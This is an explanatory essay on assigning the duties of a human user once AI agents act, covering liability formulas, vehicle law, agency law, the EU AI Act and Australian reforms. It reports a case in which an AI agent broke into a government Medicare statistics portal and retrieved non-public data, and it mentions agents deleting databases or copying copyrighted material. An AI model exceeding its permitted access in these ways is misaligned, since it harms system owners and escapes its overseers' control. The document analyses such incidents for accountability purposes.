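The white paper left much of the allocation open. It assigned testing an agent's suitability to "either the system deployer or the user", which would be a DOUBLE in the reactor table. It didn't settle when the user is responsible for stopping an agent, and how several companies should divide a shared role was outside its scope. Shavit and colleagues said they had no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability. That was reasonable in 2023, when they judged that systems like GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Now that companies let agents change live systems,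 it is no longer a good reason to leave the cells empty.

Some proposals from 2026 set firmer consequences. Krook would hold users and the people whom agents hire strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent. Users who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards would commit an offence based on intent. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks, and would have corporate governance duties. This would close much of the gap in criminal law, but a hired courier could become another moral crumple zone unless "common knowledge" is limited to what a courier could realistically know.

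Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, treat accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can question the explanation and impose a consequence. The duty table could therefore include a column showing whom each duty holder answers to. In Tempe, that column would have exposed weak oversight, because the driver answered to Uber, which rarely checked the recordings, and Uber operated in a state with no safety-focused approval process for testing.

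Cranefield and Oren also want software agents to give and demand such explanations themselves. An agent could usefully report a failure to another agent and receive a corrected plan, provided the report comes from the tool log. But threatening an agent with sanctions may achieve little unless it is designed to respond to them, and an agent can't compensate anyone. A person or company still has to answer for the harm.

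### Computing shares of responsibility

In May 2026, a group led from the University of Liverpool proposed using records of what an agent did to calculate each party's share of responsibility. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "provenance" for a record that links each step to the components behind it, and each component to the party that built, deployed or maintained it. Before deployment, every party would also use a "responsibility envelope", which is close to the duty table, to document its obligations and when it must intervene.

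The calculation starts with a party's causal contribution:

κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, if the party's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed party in its role could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but failed to. The shares add up to 1.

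Suppose one of the three reactors overheats, and investigators estimate that the events leading up to it made overheating 80% likely. They replay the night in a simulator, changing one party's conduct each time.

| Party and contribution | Chance of overheating without it | κ | Foreseeable? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: an update that misreads a sensor | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes | 40% |
| Deployer: a temperature limit set too high | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes | 30% |
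| Supervisor: an alarm not answered in time | 0.60 | 0.20 | Yes | 20% |
| Principal: an order for a hotter batch | 0.70 | 0.10 | No | 0% |
| Institutions | | | | 10% |

These invented contributions add up to 1, but real ones don't have to. If each party alone could certainly have prevented the accident, each would have a κ of 0.80, however careless or careful it had been. The rules also don't determine how much goes to institutions. The table gives them the principal's 10%, but the investigators could instead divide it among the other three parties, whose shares would become about 44%, 33% and 22%. Both results satisfy the conditions. If no institution could have prevented the accident, the shares would still total 100%, but only because the definition requires it.

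The supervisor's 20% share is a more serious problem. Suppose she was dealing with an alarm on another reactor, so she could foresee the danger but not prevent it. Porter and colleagues would say that she wasn't morally responsible because she lacked control. The formula tests for cause and foreseeability but not separately for control, and another of its rules requires a share above zero for any party whose contribution was foreseeable. The calculation could therefore make her a moral crumple zone. Investigators could avoid this by deciding that her late response wasn't a "relevant decision", but they would then be making the moral judgement themselves before the calculation.

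The Tempe case also shows why causal shares can't settle blame. The collision would not have happened if Herzberg had not been crossing, so her κ would be at least as large as anyone's. Hu and colleagues would exclude her because they count only parties that develop, deploy or maintain the system. That choice is sensible, but it is a judgement about who owes duties to whom, and it can't be made from causal evidence alone. A court would also have to decide whether a party owed a duty and breached it. A deployer with a 5% causal share might have been reckless even if the developer, with 40%, took every reasonable care.

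Hu and colleagues accept that people must supply some of these judgements. In a fuller version of their method, each party gets a score on dimensions such as standards and professionalism, and people choose the weights. A party that scores 0.6 on standards and 0.2 on professionalism has a share of 0.4 if the two count equally, but 0.28 if professionalism counts four times as much. Hu and colleagues see choosing the weights as an advantage because it brings disagreements about values into the open. It can also change a party's share even when the evidence stays the same.

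The experiments support a smaller claim. Monitors trained to predict, partway through a run, whether an agent would fail did substantially better than chance on four benchmarks. But a monitor can predict a failure without identifying its cause. In one benchmark, a warning sign was that the agent had typed an error message such as "out of stock", which looks more like a symptom than a cause. Estimating κ requires replaying events with one thing changed. The proposal also requires testing every combination of components that might run together, and thirty tools can form more than a billion combinations.

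Provenance is still worth recording, because legal and moral judgements depend on facts that people often dispute after an accident. A log can show which model version was running, who changed the temperature limit, and whether anyone told the contractor about the update. In the supervisor's case, the log should record when each alarm reached her and how many others she was already handling.

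## How does the law assign the duties the user had?

A duty table like the one for the three reactors binds only the companies that agree to it. Everyone else has to rely on the law, much of which assumes that a person was driving, buying or running the machine. Lawmakers and legal scholars have suggested several ways to reassign that person's duties. These proposals are easiest to compare by which duties move, who receives them, and what the former user still owes.

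### The computer driver

When a careless driver injures someone in the United States, the victim can sue for negligence, and the jury compares the driver with a reasonably careful person. If software was driving, the victim can sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but may need expensive experts to show what was wrong with the software.

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, suggest a simpler claim for victims. Legislatures would create a legal category called a "computer driver", and anyone who suffers a loss because an automated vehicle drove negligently could bring a negligence claim against its manufacturer. The manufacturer would pay because the computer driver is a legal fiction with no money of its own. Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose a standard of care under which a court or jury could find negligence whenever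 the computer driver showed less care than it would expect of an attentive and unimpaired person in similar circumstances.

Suppose a robotaxi detects a pedestrian more than five seconds before reaching her, as the test car in Tempe did, but brakes only in the last second. The jury would ask whether an attentive person would have braked sooner, and wouldn't need to know why the software misclassified her. The manufacturer could still argue that the pedestrian was partly at fault, because the proposal keeps the ordinary rules on shared fault.

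The category also determines who makes the rules. In the US, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while the states regulate drivers and driving. That division becomes unclear when equipment does the driving. Widen and Koopman want to prevent responsibility for liability rules from shifting to the federal government.

A human standard works for the articulated-bus crash, since any attentive driver would have seen the back half of the bus. But where a machine could do better than a person, the same standard might excuse a crash that the machine could easily have avoided, such as hitting a pedestrian its sensors can detect in complete darkness. A negligence claim also requires a loss, so a claim would probably fail if a robotaxi blocked an ambulance but nobody could prove that this harmed the patient.

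### Handing control back

Duties are harder to assign for cars that drive themselves only part of the time. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, by Widen and Koopman, proposes four operating modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and rules for passing responsibility from the machine to the human. Under these rules, the human driver could not be contributorily negligent as a matter of law during part of the handover, whatever a jury thought of her reactions.

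Contributory negligence is carelessness by the victim that helped cause her own injury. In most US states it reduces her damages. If her injuries cost $1 million and she was 30% at fault, she would receive $700,000. In a few states, she can receive nothing if she was even slightly at fault.

Suppose, for illustration, that the protected period is ten seconds. If the car alerts the driver and crashes four seconds later, the manufacturer can't reduce her damages by arguing that she was slow to look up. If it crashes 14 seconds after the alert, the manufacturer can argue that she should have taken over. Without such a rule, a car could sound an alert one second before impact and leave its occupant with part of the blame. Widen and Koopman call this an overbroad liability shield, which can create a moral crumple zone.

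A fixed handover period is crude, because ten seconds might be plenty on an empty motorway and far too short at a complicated junction. An alternative is for courts to judge each handover on its facts, but *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* predicts that this would delay legal certainty and produce inconsistent results across states.

Under this proposal, the duty to drive carefully moves to the manufacturer while the car drives itself. The former driver still has to respond to an alert, but only once she has had time to do so.

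### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Great Britain divides these duties differently by statute. A vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" before the government authorises it. According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or monitors the road in order to step in immediately.

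The Act recognises two kinds of journey. In the first, the vehicle has a user-in-charge, a person inside who may have to take over. While the self-driving feature is on, she is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. In the second, nobody in the vehicle has to take over, and a licensed operator oversees the journey. In both, an authorised self-driving entity, often the manufacturer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

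| The driver's old duty | Journey with a user-in-charge | Journey without one |
|---|---|---|
| Drive safely and legally | Authorised entity | Authorised entity |
| Take over when the vehicle asks | User-in-charge | Nobody in the vehicle |
| Deal with a breakdown | User-in-charge, once she has control | Licensed operator |
| Check that the vehicle is fit to leave | User-in-charge, or the company that runs the fleet | Licensed operator, with the company that maintains the vehicle |

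When the user-in-charge needs to take over driving, the vehicle issues a "transition demand" and gives her a set time to respond. Her immunity ends when that time runs out, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. The vehicle must still be able to deal safely with her failure to respond, so the design can't depend on a sleeping user-in-charge waking up. She also keeps duties unrelated to how the vehicle drives, such as making sure children wear seat belts.

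The Tempe driver would have had no such immunity, because her car needed constant monitoring and so couldn't have passed the test. The Act therefore doesn't give immunity to a driver who is still needed to watch the road. Compensation is covered separately by the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

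Of the duties in the table, the fitness check is the least settled. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the hypothetical example of an automated lorry that returns to its depot with mud over a forward sensor and has to leave again at 5 am. A human driver would have wiped the sensor without consulting a procedure. If nobody cleans it and the lorry hits another vehicle, investigators will probably ask why the lorry left the depot as well as whether its software malfunctioned.

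Even the word "operator" can cause confusion. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* points out that British haulage law already uses it for the holder of a goods vehicle licence. If one company holds that licence and another oversees the driverless journeys, each may think the other is "the operator" responsible for the sensor.

#### How much of the Act is working?

Much of this division isn't operating yet. The government has put regulations before Parliament on two parts of the Act:

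- In April 2026 it introduced a permit scheme for passenger services such as robotaxis. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) reports one change after consultation, which allows wider sharing of information with emergency responders.
- In July it reserved words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised or listed vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), a breach can carry up to two years in prison.

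The safety standard was still a draft in October. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* lists ten proposed principles, which include interacting safely with emergency services and operating only within the vehicle's design limits. Koopman and Widen identified both as duties that drivers used to perform without anyone writing them down. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that the draft sets the standard at "a careful and competent human driver", which is higher than the average driver. Parliament still has to approve the draft, and the government expected to consult on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year.

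Insurers are waiting for rules on data. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) forecasts wider deployment from 2027 and notes that an insurer needs the vehicle's records to establish whether a person or the system was in control. The Act's distinction between the two does little to help a victim if nobody can show which was in control when the crash happened.

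### Agency law and its missing party

Courts have long judged whether people drive carefully, but general-purpose software agents do many other jobs. Some lawyers have therefore turned to agency law, which governs people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the definition of agency in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. Under that definition, a principal agrees that another person, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, with the power to affect her legal relations.

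Suppose a diner tells a human assistant to book a table and pay a deposit of up to $50. If he agrees to $40, she has to pay it, because he acted within the authority she gave him. If he agrees to $200, she may still have to pay, provided her conduct gave the restaurant good reason to think he could agree to that much. She can then claim the loss from him, because he disobeyed her. If her conduct gave the restaurant no such reason, the restaurant can claim from him instead.

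A software agent can't take on the user's legal duties. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that current law treats AI as property, which has no legal duties and can't be a defendant. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense and is an instrument of the person who uses it. When the software agrees to the $200 deposit, the loss stays with the diner or the restaurant unless one of them can recover it from the deployer or the developer.

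Companies can't avoid their obligations simply by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It relied on the law of negligent misrepresentation, so the customer's claim didn't depend on the chatbot being an agent in the legal sense.

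Mukherjee and Chang describe a harder case. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and may not have known about the copying. The developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that existing doctrines may not make anyone liable. That is probably too pessimistic if the user could see what the agents were doing, limit their access and stop them, since a court might decide that she had the ability to supervise. Their conclusion is more convincing if she could do none of these things.

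The proposed solution is for a court to examine the agent's workings as evidence about the people behind it. The agent's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. The safety design is the most useful of the three, because a missing spending limit is evidence about whoever left it out. The other two are riskier. An agent may predict an outcome that its developer could not have foreseen, so a court would still need evidence of what the developer knew.

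Roman law faced a similar problem with slaves, who could conduct business but had no legal standing. A master could give a slave a fund to trade with. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but his liability for other business related to the fund was limited to the fund's value. A modern equivalent might require a deployer to set money aside for each agent. The restaurant could then claim against that money, but a $1,000 fund would be too small to compensate someone injured by a reactor.

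Desai and Riedl doubt that applying agency law directly to software is the best approach. They would instead use the law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For example, an online shop can use its interface to restrict what an agent buys, which may work better than threatening the software with penalties. They also think computer science has neglected the duty of loyalty, under which a human travel agent shouldn't secretly favour a hotel that pays him commission. They would have developers train software agents to be loyal to the user.

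Training can make disloyalty rarer, but if it still happens the diner needs a legal claim, and she could have one only if the developer or deployer owed a duty. Under agency law, the principal is responsible for what she authorised. But when software replaces a human agent, no one takes over that agent's duties of loyalty and obedience unless a statute or contract assigns them.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

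The EU AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers before anything goes wrong. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A firm that builds a booking assistant on another company's model and sells it under its own brand is a provider. The diner who uses the assistant to book a table is neither, since private, non-professional use doesn't make someone a deployer.

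The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of electricity and water supplies, as well as safety components in certain regulated products. The calendar agent almost certainly isn't high-risk. The reactor agent isn't automatically high-risk, because the Act's list of critical infrastructure doesn't include chemical plants, but it might qualify as a safety component of regulated pressure equipment. Robotaxis mostly fall under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.

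The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it, and make it record events in logs. Under Article 14, it must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people need to be able to:

- understand the system's limits and spot malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
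- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

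The Act therefore requires the provider to make supervision possible and the deployer to appoint the supervisor. It places no duty on the supervisor personally, though her employment contract and national law may. Article 26 doesn't mention time, which the supervisor of the three reactors lacked, but a court might read "support" to include enough colleagues to answer the alarms. Article 14 requires that the supervisor be able to intervene, but not that she approve every action, so a deployer can comply and still run into the limits of human supervision.

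Providers and deployers don't have to comply with these rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. Until 2 December 2027, a company that uses an agent for recruitment doesn't have to appoint a supervisor under Article 26.

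### Product liability in the EU

The revised Product Liability Directive governs who pays after an injury. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state must put it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including software run on a remote server.

The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim shows is likely.

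A manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that appeared after it released the product. For software, this defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that replaces an agent's model every few months therefore remains liable for what the new version does. Another company that substantially modifies the agent outside the developer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer.

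The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only to individual people:

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A burst reactor injures a worker or a neighbour | Yes |
| The burst damages the neighbour's private car | Yes |
| The chemical company loses the reactor | No, because it is a company's own business property |
| An agent wipes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's live database | No, because the data are for professional use |
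| The calendar agent reveals a medical appointment | No, because a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself |
| The booking agent pays an unwanted deposit | No, because the loss is purely financial |

Most of the harm that today's office agents cause is in the lower half of this table. Victims of those losses would have to claim on a different basis, such as contract, data-protection law or negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

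The postponement of the AI Act also temporarily weakens product liability claims. Courts can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. Someone injured by a high-risk agent in early 2027 can't use the high-risk duties to trigger this presumption, because those duties won't yet apply.

The directive makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, but it doesn't make the deployer liable for using a sound agent for the wrong job. A court can reduce a user's compensation if she was at fault for ignoring clear warnings. If a third party's mistake contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes her the full amount and may have to recover part of it from that party.

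### The Medicare portal

All these rules work best for people who have some connection with the product or its seller. The Australian government had no such connection when an OpenAI agent entered one of its systems on 18 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on government documents, reports that the agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

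The agent retrieved public and non-public data. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public data included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The dates below are Australian, so the intrusion falls on 19 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
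| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

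At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he now thought it better to tell people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company promised to notify those affected immediately in future.

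A reporting deadline would have helped less than people angry about the delay might expect. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within three days of documenting the incident, its email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner. If the agency had still taken five days to respond, the portal would have gone offline after 62 days instead of 88. Most of those 62 days passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done. A duty to notify therefore also needs a duty to monitor, because a company that doesn't look for incidents will have nothing to report.

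### What does a company owe to outsiders?

A person researching medical spending would normally have given up when a website refused her access. As the user, she had a duty to strangers not to break in, and the police could have investigated her if she had. When an agent breaks in, the intent that many offences require may be missing, since OpenAI says it didn't intend the agent to do this. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that it isn't clear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation.

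Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer interviewed in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, doubts that a company could avoid responsibility by saying its AI acted on its own. But a victim can't complain about an intrusion it doesn't know about. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify the people it belonged to. Here that organisation was the victim, and only the company whose agent had entered the portal knew about the intrusion.

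The outsider's most urgent claim is therefore to a warning that reaches somebody who can act. OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half in an inbox for public tip-offs. A useful warning would also include the agent's logs, so that the victim can check the company's account of what the agent accessed. Services Australia spent several days reviewing its own logs to do this. The outsider's next claim is for the cost of the investigation and repairs, which it had no chance to price into a contract.

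The EU AI Act only partly meets this need. Once its high-risk rules apply, providers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. Serious incidents include outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a copied set of health statistics might not qualify. The Act also excludes much research and testing before a product's release, so it may not cover what OpenAI's agent did in an internal evaluation.

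### Australia's proposed rules

The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for companies with the most advanced models and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties, including security controls during development, independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents to the government. The government left the definitions of "incident" and "rapidly" for later.

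The government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare case. One suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it didn't take reasonable steps to stop it. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the software had intent. The offence fits the Medicare case well, since one company both developed and ran the agent. It would fit less well if a hospital gave a sound agent far too much access, because the deployer would then be at fault.

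The parliamentary inquiry has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), dated 2 December, says the committee wants active risk monitoring, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. The monitoring is welcome, given how long the Medicare intrusion went unrecorded. The committee also calls for accountability when agents do tasks that people or companies would otherwise do. This recommendation comes closest to replacing the user's duties in general, but a statute would still have to specify who holds them. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

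If a company has to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, the committee would also bar regulators from using that information to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. This should encourage early reports, including incomplete ones. The drawback is that a regulator may know about a serious failure and be unable to punish it without separate evidence, much of which only the company holds. The protection seems worth having if a company loses it by reporting late, since the public benefit is faster reporting.

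The proposed notices would go to the government, which would have suited the Medicare case because the government was the victim. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and many victims of future incidents will be private companies. Unless the bill also requires notice to affected organisations, these companies will depend on officials to pass on the warning. Australian officials took nine days to pass OpenAI's email to the prime minister's office.
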